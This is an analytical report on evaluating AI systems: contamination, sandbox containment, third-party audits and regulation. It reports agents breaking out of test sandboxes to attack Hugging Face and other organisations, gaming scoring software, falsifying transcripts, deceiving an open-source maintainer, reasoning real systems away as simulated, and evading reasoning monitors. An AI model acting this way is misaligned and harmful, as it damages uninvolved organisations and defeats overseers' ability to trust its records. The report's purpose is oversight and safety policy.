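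The questions may not stay secret. An evaluator who tests a model on the developer's computers has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator would have trouble checking that the developer complied. Replacing the questions regularly is safer, and it also lets testers measure contamination. They could write new questions by the same method as the old ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. If a model got 80% on the published questions and 60% on 200 new ones, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap, because the margin of error on the new score is about seven points.

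Keeping the questions secret would have done little to stop Sol, which looked for hidden answers during the test. Testers need to keep the answers and the scoring software where the model can't reach them. A model can still recognise that it is being tested if new questions look like those in other tests.

Unannounced tests have a similar gap. A surprise visit to a Volkswagen dealer would have achieved nothing if inspectors had then run the standard laboratory test, because the car's software detected it. An AI tester who uses an ordinary customer account can stop the developer from preparing a special version, but the model may still recognise the test from what the tester writes.

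Testing the product as sold wouldn't have been enough to catch Volkswagen either, because Cars A and B had already been driven for thousands of miles and both passed in California's laboratory. Testing the product as sold is more useful for AI, because institutes such as AISI often test versions that customers can't get. They should repeat part of the test on the public version, and again after major updates.

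### Comparing tests with real use

Comparing laboratory and road emissions exposed Volkswagen because Thompson and colleagues could measure the same gas from the same car in both places. The excess on the road was so large that testing three cars was enough to reveal it.

Differences between an AI model's behaviour in tests and in real use could be much harder to detect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of test tasks and 0.2% of real ones. An evaluator would need about 23,500 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Developers handle far more tasks than that, but outside evaluators usually don't. Someone also has to judge whether the model misbehaved in each task, which is harder than measuring a gas. Customers may not want strangers reading their conversations.

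Scoring real tasks seems the most promising remedy, since it doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use. A regulator could ask developers to score a random sample of real tasks by the same rules as their tests, and let outside evaluators check part of the sample. Developers could start with their own staff's use of a model, where privacy is less of an obstacle. OpenAI already monitors its staff's use closely enough to have found the incidents it shared with METR.

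### Looking inside

Contag and colleagues found Volkswagen's defeat device by examining the engine software. They built a tool to search for it in 926 versions of that software and found potential defeat devices in 406, or 44%. All the versions were for one family of engine computers, which the researchers knew Volkswagen had used, so the 44% can't be applied to diesels in general. The tool could also miss devices that worked differently from the known one. The researchers found a second device, in the Fiat 500X, by studying the software manually.

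The method Contag and colleagues used depended on technical documents from Bosch, which made the engine computers. Car enthusiasts had been trading these documents, but a regulator could demand them. It should ask suppliers as well as carmakers, because Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created both devices and that the carmakers then enabled them.

Testers don't always need to read the code to find suspicious behaviour. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method that uses only vehicle tests. But reading the code can explain a strange test result, and it might have shortened the 18 months that regulators spent questioning Volkswagen.

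AI models have no equivalent of Bosch's documents, because training sets the numbers inside a model and no engineer writes down what each one does. A model's written reasoning is easier to read than those numbers. While solving one SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.2 wrote that it remembered a feature from a later version of the software, which helped to reveal the contamination. METR also had access to Sol's reasoning.

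This evidence could disappear if developers penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, because the models might learn to leave out their bad intentions. Testers who rely on this evidence should therefore ask developers how they trained the model. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the written reasoning. It adds that checking whether a model has learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

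### What secrecy costs

Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but at least 82 of the 500 still had serious flaws. Because the problems were public, any developer or researcher could look for such flaws. A secret benchmark, such as the NSA's classified one, could easily have as many flaws, but outsiders couldn't look for them.

Testers can reduce this drawback by publishing retired questions. Outsiders could then check the quality of past tests and judge whether to trust the people who write the new ones. Independent reviewers could also inspect the current questions under a confidentiality agreement. Neither arrangement would help a developer much in training for the next test, if the new questions are different enough.

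Confidentiality agreements can also keep conclusions from the public. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A better contract would let the company remove trade secrets and let the evaluator keep its test questions secret, but would not let the company block the evaluator's conclusions.

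## How safe are the testing facilities themselves?

OpenAI's right to review METR's report was meant to protect the company from what an evaluator might reveal. In the summer of 2026 it became clear that outsiders also needed protection from the evaluations themselves, because AI agents under test had broken into the systems of uninvolved organisations.

A facility that tests dangerous capabilities is itself a hazard. Testers switch off safeguards to measure what a model could do for an attacker. They keep records of which attacks work, which a criminal could use. In a hacking test, they also tell an AI agent to attack something, and they may run the test thousands of times.

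The version of an AI system tested in the laboratory can be far more dangerous than the product. In one hacking test, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce its agents' tendency to break into surrounding systems more than 100-fold.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. Each was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, with access to a service that supplied software packages. They used that service to contact each other and reach the internet.

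METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring software. METR thinks they carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents obtained passwords and downloaded four private code repositories.

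OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

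The monitoring had partly worked, much as the 2014 penetration test of Fiat Chrysler's radios had, but OpenAI had no rule for acting on a warning. The company also says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July, after another alarm on its own systems, and told Hugging Face that day. The attack might have lasted longer if Hugging Face had monitored its systems less closely.

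METR's investigation has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, making it look as though the agents had run different commands. The falsifications were small, but testers rely on transcripts to work out what happened, so they also need records that the agents can't alter.

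### Tests that should have been sealed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 runs found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. All three cases involved test environments run by Irregular, a security company. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it on.

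In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

OpenAI reported on 4 August that its models had also reached the internet through a misconfigured test from Irregular, and that a fictional target's name had again matched a real domain. Developers hire outside testers partly to get a second opinion, but a mistake by a shared contractor can affect several developers at once.

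Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A tester who tried a few hundred runs would probably see no break-ins. But a developer that runs tests on this scale can still harm several organisations.

The victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. In a letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office (2026) complains that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. Anthropic (2026) later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed and which had gone undetected for about seven months. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

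Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had arguably been reasonable in treating everything they encountered as part of the exercise. It was somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped when it identified its target as real.

After more analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them keep going. When Anthropic reran parts of Mythos 5's attack with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its earlier good behaviour may have been luck.

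Anthropic still believes that properly sealed environments would have prevented all four incidents. A facility can therefore fix the immediate problem by sealing its environments, without changing the model, but any later mistake in the sealing could lead to similar incidents.

### Internet access by choice

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on because the agents needed to download tools and its testers wanted to know what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

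In the worst incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says several attempts came close to succeeding and that people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures don't give a reliable comparison because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them, which can happen when a laboratory doesn't clean up between runs.

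| Tester | Internet access | Unauthorised activity | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, except through a package service | Hugging Face break-in, 11–13 July | Internal alarm on 19 July, linked to the break-in a day later |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Left on by mistake | Four incidents, the earliest in January | Searches of old transcripts in July and August |
| AISI | Left on by choice | 19 actions, 25–28 July | Unusual network traffic on 28 July |

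AISI was the quickest to notice its agents misbehaving, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. But the misbehavior began four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in and two days after Anthropic halted its own hacking tests. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and didn't reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

### Evaluators as a way in

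Outside evaluators can also put a model at risk if they lose control of their access to it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

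Their framework has seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues match these risks against six types of access, which range from sending the model questions to inspecting its internals or using the developer's computers. For example, someone who can only ask questions can't copy the model directly but might still learn how to get past its safeguards. For each risk, they propose technical, procedural or contractual protections and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should provide them. One of their principles is that evaluators should get no more access than they need, and only for a limited time.

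*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a newsletter article, relays a report that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that nobody has mapped or standardised these risks well, so developers restrict access and evaluators can't do their work properly. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about whether people could lose control of a model. Apollo would benefit from more access, but its point is reasonable, because shutting out all evaluators would remove the security risk they pose but also prevent them from examining the model.

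RUSI's framework appeared in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, and its categories mostly describe people who steal, misuse or mishandle access. None specifically covers an agent that attacks third parties during a test. The framework also excludes government evaluators, so it wouldn't have applied to AISI. A later version could fill both gaps fairly easily.

### What the testers changed

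OpenAI shut down the internal research model and others derived from it, and stopped running ExploitGym. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. It is also extending its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. If a serious alarm goes off and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

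OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI designed the monitoring knowing what the attack looked like, and its staff had let the tests continue after the alarm on 27 June. Expecting staff to pause when in doubt is probably the more valuable change.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices it now asks of every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

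- Keep the test off the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the environment first, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- Tell the model what is off limits, as an instruction and not as a description of the environment.
- Monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and end any run that goes out of scope.

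The rule about instructions corrects a mistake made in all four of Anthropic's incidents, where the models were told "You have no internet access." This was false, and it gave them a reason to treat real systems as fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would have remained valid even with the connection open. In AISI's test of Astra, one extra sentence about scope greatly reduced unauthorised actions, which supports stating the limits plainly.

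Monitoring a model's reasoning isn't enough alone. When Anthropic ran a new reasoning monitor on the old transcripts, the monitor missed Mythos 5's attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably. AISI's first warning also came from network traffic.

AISI is building tighter network controls for its hacking exercises, along with monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Its testers must now justify internet access each time. Its guidelines already recommended matching the containment to the test, so getting people to follow them when they're in a hurry may be harder.

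### What other laboratories have to do

Laboratories in other fields have separate rules for producing accurate results and for containing hazards. The main international standard for producing accurate results is ISO/IEC 17025, which covers testing and calibration laboratories. It requires competent and impartial staff, methods the laboratory has shown to work, calibrated equipment, an uncertainty estimate for each result, and records detailed enough for someone to retrace the work. If a laboratory discovers a test went wrong, it must decide whether the result still stands and tell the customer when necessary. Accreditation bodies check laboratories against the standard.

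Biologists use biosafety levels to keep laboratories safe for their neighbours, which ISO/IEC 17025 is not designed to do. American guidance defines four levels, and a laboratory chooses one by assessing the microbe and the planned work. The last column of the table is a rough sketch of an equivalent for AI.

| Level | Typical microbe | Main protections | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
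| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill | Open bench, handwashing | Released model with safeguards on: ordinary computer |
| 2 | Causes moderate disease | Restricted access, cabinets for work that creates splashes or aerosols | Reduced safeguards but no tools: named users, access that expires |
| 3 | Can cause serious disease through the air | Inward airflow, two sets of self-closing doors | Agents with hacking tasks: no internet, live monitoring |
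| 4 | Often fatal, with no vaccine or treatment | Sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, a shower on leaving | New model with hacking tasks and no safeguards: two independent barriers, which testers have already attacked |

Containment levels are harder to write for AI than for biology, for two reasons. Biologists usually know roughly how dangerous a microbe is before they choose a level, whereas testers examine a new model because they don't know what it can do. Testers should therefore start at a high level and move down as results come in. An AI model might also look for weaknesses in its containment, which a microbe can't do. Staff at level 3 and 4 laboratories check their containment before opening and at least once a year, but an AI facility would need to test its containment by attacking it, and do so again whenever a more capable model arrived.

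The AI standard should also cover competence and containment together, because bad tests contributed to the break-ins. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible to complete within bounds. Two of Anthropic's incidents began after a model couldn't reach its intended target. Checking that a task has a solution is part of quality control, and it also removes one reason for an agent to go out of bounds.

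Among the organisations involved in these incidents, Anthropic has come closest to drafting such a standard. Its practices cover isolation, checks, scope and monitoring, but they apply only to Anthropic and its partners. They don't provide for an outside inspector or set a deadline for testers to tell the victims. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a note on an event in May 2026, says there is still no shared operational definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards. A standards body could combine Anthropic's practices with RUSI's framework and add the missing parts.

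### Should a hacking test use the real internet?

A sealed test can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Human hackers look things up and download tools, so a model that can do neither during a test may perform worse than it would for a criminal. A developer might then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation.

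As a compromise, testers can seal the test environment and let in only what the agent needs. OpenAI did roughly this with its package service, which then became the way out of the environment. Any such opening needs as much protection as the rest of the environment. Giving the agent a fixed copy of the tools it needs, with no live connection, would be safer.

AISI's work provides some evidence about how much realism adds to a test. Its open test in July showed that agents would try to deceive real people, which AISI had never seen before. In September, its simulated test of Astra found attempts at the same kind of supply-chain attack without putting outsiders at risk, and the testers could repeat the simulation 500 times. Developers can therefore probably learn most of what they need to know about this behaviour from a sealed test.

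A simulation is less useful for estimating how often a model would do the same thing on the real internet. When Anthropic recreated Mythos 5's incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. On the real internet, they might have held back, or they might have convinced themselves that it was also a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

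Even so, sealed tests should be the default for models with their safeguards off. A developer can add a safety margin in case a sealed test underestimates a model, whereas an open test that goes wrong harms people who never agreed to take part, such as the volunteer who had to work out whether several strangers were real. When testers need a live target, they could ask organisations to offer their systems, as companies already do when they hire penetration testers, and block the agent from reaching anything else.

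## Who should test AI systems, and who should pay for it?

The testers whose agents attacked outsiders in 2026 included a developer, a contractor and a government institute. Independent researchers also test models, often through ordinary customer accounts. Any of these testers can do competent work, but they have different reasons to report a failure or keep quiet about it.

| Who tests | Reasons to report a failure | Reasons to keep quiet |
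|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can fix it before customers or attackers find it | A delayed release, bad publicity, evidence for a lawsuit |
| A private auditor paid by the developer | A reputation for honest work | Losing the client |
| A government institute | Finding failures is its job, and it needs no fees from the developer | Losing voluntary access, or embarrassing its own government |
| Independent researchers | Publications and professional recognition | Losing access, or a legal threat from the developer |

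Independent researchers may also exaggerate minor flaws, since reporting that a model works well rarely gets attention. Paid auditors have the most direct conflict of interest. A reputation for honesty brings them work only if clients want an honest auditor, and the laboratories that tested computer products for vendors often found that their clients did not want one.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

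The best evidence on this conflict comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where a court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits from 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test whether changing how auditors were chosen and paid would make their reports more honest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

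Under the ordinary system, a plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

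The trial covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the ordinary system, and the others got a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

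Towards the end, the engineers also made these "back-checks" at a sample of ordinary plants. The table, calculated from the trial's regression results, shows how often each side found pollution within the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Back-checks within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Ordinary auditors also reported about 37% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, but only 10% of the back-check readings fell there. A reading in that band counts as compliant but isn't low enough to look suspicious.

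Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants in the reformed group. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than plants in the ordinary group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and among the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so an honest report put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk.

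Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at once. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

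### How much of this applies to AI?

An AI developer that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly, so AI would not be unusual. The remedies would need some changes for AI, though.

Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, all trained to take the same measurements. A regulator might find only a few teams qualified to test whether a frontier model can help someone build biological weapons, and each would need time to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year when they need this kind of start-up time.

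Back-checks would also have to cover a larger share of reports. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. An AI evaluator might write only two reports a year, and if both were false, the chance would be 36%. The regulator could afford to check most reports in such a small market.

It's harder to decide what an AI back-check should measure. Two engineers who sample the same waste water should get similar numbers, but good red teams may not find the same flaws. If a second team finds a flaw that the first didn't report, the first may have been dishonest, careless or just unlucky. Planted flaws would give a clearer answer, and Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that proposes a similar check on monitors. An AI regulator would need the developer's help to plant flaws in a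 model.

Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but often had a financial reason not to do it accurately. AI evaluators also miss failures because they have too little time or access to the system. Independent payment wouldn't solve those problems, so the Gujarat trial is stronger evidence about auditors' honesty than about the quality of AI tests.

### Letting the maker certify its own work

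In US aircraft certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft makers to check parts of a design on its behalf while the makers continue to pay them. The FAA used to appoint many of these employees itself, but by the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the company chose them and its managers supervised them.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. The FAA staff responsible for pilot training didn't know that MCAS could now operate at low speed, and they let Boeing leave it out of the manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff.

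The FAA had also delegated much of the safety assessment of the flight controls to Boeing, which left it less able to notice that something was wrong. Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes, since a company can deceive even a regulator that does all its own testing. But in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA reported possible undue pressure. Their problem was similar to that of the Gujarat auditors, because their careers depended on the company whose work they were checking.

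Regulators delegate because makers have more engineers and know the product better. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on makers' employees, so one terrible failure doesn't show that the agency should have done everything itself. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the makers' employees who act on its behalf.

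AI developers already run most of the tests on their models, and a regulator could reasonably accept their results on routine matters, but it should run the tests of new and dangerous capabilities itself. The change to MCAS also suggests that a developer should have to tell the regulator whenever it alters something the regulator has already assessed, such as by retraining a model after a test.

### Choosing between public and private testers

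Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, look for a general rule on which auditing work governments should do themselves. They compare nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They divide an audit into developing the method, collecting evidence and judging that evidence, because a different organisation can do each part.

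Their method for choosing an auditor has three steps. The first is to judge how critical the audit is, based on the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking the company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information. A highly critical audit needs a public body or experts appointed by one. The second step is to determine who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them up. The third is to choose the type of auditor that best fits both findings.

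Suppose a test measures whether a new model, with its safeguards reduced, would help someone make a biological weapon. The potential harm is enormous, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Checking the developer's claims requires both biologists and people skilled at getting answers out of a model, and a record of the most helpful answers would be useful to a terrorist. The first step therefore rules out an auditor chosen by the developer. At the second step, only a few companies build such models, so a public body could handle the number of tests even if it works slowly, and it could borrow specialists. The third step gives the job to a government institute, which would appoint outside experts. The developer could help run the test but wouldn't judge the result.

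By the same method, however, private evaluators could run a standard multiple-choice test under public oversight, because the test is cheap to repeat and reveals little that an attacker could use. Stein and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for most audits of a company's management and security.

These answers depend heavily on how dangerous AI is. Stein and colleagues score each industry from 1 to 3 by averaging seven factors, such as potential harm and the rarity of the skills needed. Company accounts get 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity gets 2.66, while advanced AI could get anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Some of their measures are also crude, such as using the number of Google News results to estimate public concern.

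A more basic limitation is that the method shows who does the testing in other industries but doesn't measure how well that testing works. Aviation is one of the examples of heavy public involvement, and this didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes. The method is useful as a list of questions to ask about a particular test, but an experiment like Gujarat's would be much better evidence for the answers.

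Public testing on this scale would need far more people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for AI audits, based on an industry worth $25 billion in 2024. CAISI's budget couldn't pay for that many staff. Stein and colleagues suggest funding government institutes and outside auditors through a mix of taxes and industry fees.

### How much should testers see?

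A tester with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as through a public interface. White-box access lets the tester examine the model's internal workings, and gray-box access is anything in between. Stein and colleagues use these terms as defined by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit.

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra supports them, because the testers relied on reading the model's reasoning and on having the cyber classifiers turned off. An attacker who steals a model, or downloads an open one, won't be limited to the public interface either.

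Developers' main objections are about secrecy and security. A model's internals are valuable trade secrets, and unauthorized people can get hold of evaluators' access or records. Stein and colleagues take these risks seriously, and they prefer public bodies partly because governments can give their staff security clearances. They also warn that companies may keep what they learn to themselves, as oil companies did with their research on climate change.

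The risks don't justify refusing deeper access altogether, because testers can work in the developer's offices, on its computers, without taking a copy of the model. How much access they should get depends on the threat being tested. An email account may be enough to test whether a fraudster could hijack a shop's agent. To test what a foreign intelligence service could do with a stolen model, they need the model without its safeguards and probably access to its internals.

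Developers have a stronger case for withholding some results from the public than from a regulator. But an evaluator who can't keep records can't prove afterwards that the test was done properly, and nobody else can check the work. The regulator could hold a sealed copy of the evidence so that the test can be checked later.

### Illinois requires an audit

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Annual audits begin in January 2028. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the audits as the main difference from similar laws in California and New York.

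A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the signed law lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest forms of pressure, but a developer that dislikes a report could still hire someone else the following year. The audit clause doesn't include random assignment, central payment or back-checks, the changes that Duflo and colleagues tested.

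Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can ask to see the report, but the bill allows redactions in their copy too.

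The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, such as following its own published safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the auditor doesn't have to attack the model. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore get an excellent report, though an auditor could notice if the developer had skipped tests it promised to run.

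### California regulates the auditors

California enacted two laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a company to have an audit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said that industry shouldn't "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. OpenAI supported both bills. BSA, a software trade association, opposed them, though it welcomed amendments that made clear audits weren't required and removed a proposed state commission on AI standards. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports BSA's concern that California would add to a patchwork of different rules.

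Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state from 2029. Auditors can't take a job if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. They must keep their reports for ten years, and the state can remove them from the register for violations.

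SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations, which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. They must report every year on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence. These reports would help the public judge the auditors, but wouldn't necessarily reveal their findings.

Companies that want an audit will presumably choose and pay the auditor themselves, and negotiate what the auditor can see. SB 813 gives them a reason to want an audit, because a court can consider it if someone sues over harm caused by a model. It's sensible that the audit isn't conclusive, because otherwise a company could buy protection from the most lenient auditor on the register. A court should ask who chose the auditor and how hard the auditor tried to make the model fail.

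### Evaluators inside the companies

Nine days later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that speeds up parts of both laws. In it, he also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on whether verification organisations should work inside frontier AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company on 12 September to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

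On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so each company can decide whom to hire, what to show them and what to publish, unless it makes a binding agreement. The same is true of the pledges on embedded evaluators.

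An evaluator working inside a company could learn things a yearly audit would miss. At OpenAI, an embedded evaluator might have seen the warnings that came before the Hugging Face break-in and pressed the company to stop the tests. For this to help, the evaluator would need access to incident reports as they come in and the right to tell a regulator or the public if the company ignores them.

Spending every day with the company's staff could also make an evaluator less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others arguing that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome some of this bias, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. Moving embedded evaluators between companies every few years would help, although they would need time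 to learn how each new company works.

Developers can pay for testing without choosing the evaluators. A regulator could charge each company a fee based on its revenue, put the fees in a common fund, and use the fund to hire and assign evaluators. Companies would probably pay for much of the testing under any of these arrangements, so they would have more reason to object to losing control over who evaluates them than to the cost.

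## What can be done when a flaw is found after approval?

A test result describes an AI system as it was when tested, regardless of who ran or paid for the test. The result can go out of date when the product changes or, as CAISI's hijacking tests showed, when someone invents a better attack on the unchanged product.

In 2026 the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that helped with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention the case in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, where they complain more broadly that researchers who find such flaws often have nowhere safe to report them.

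### When to test again

Small changes in how a company assembles a product can make it easier to attack. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, participants attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which ran alongside a separate filter called WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers had connected the two more permissively than they realised. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system sent the request back to OLMo with extra instructions to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier, and certifying OLMo and WildGuard separately would not have revealed the problem.

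A standard could require new tests after events like these:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains or replaces the model | Everything |
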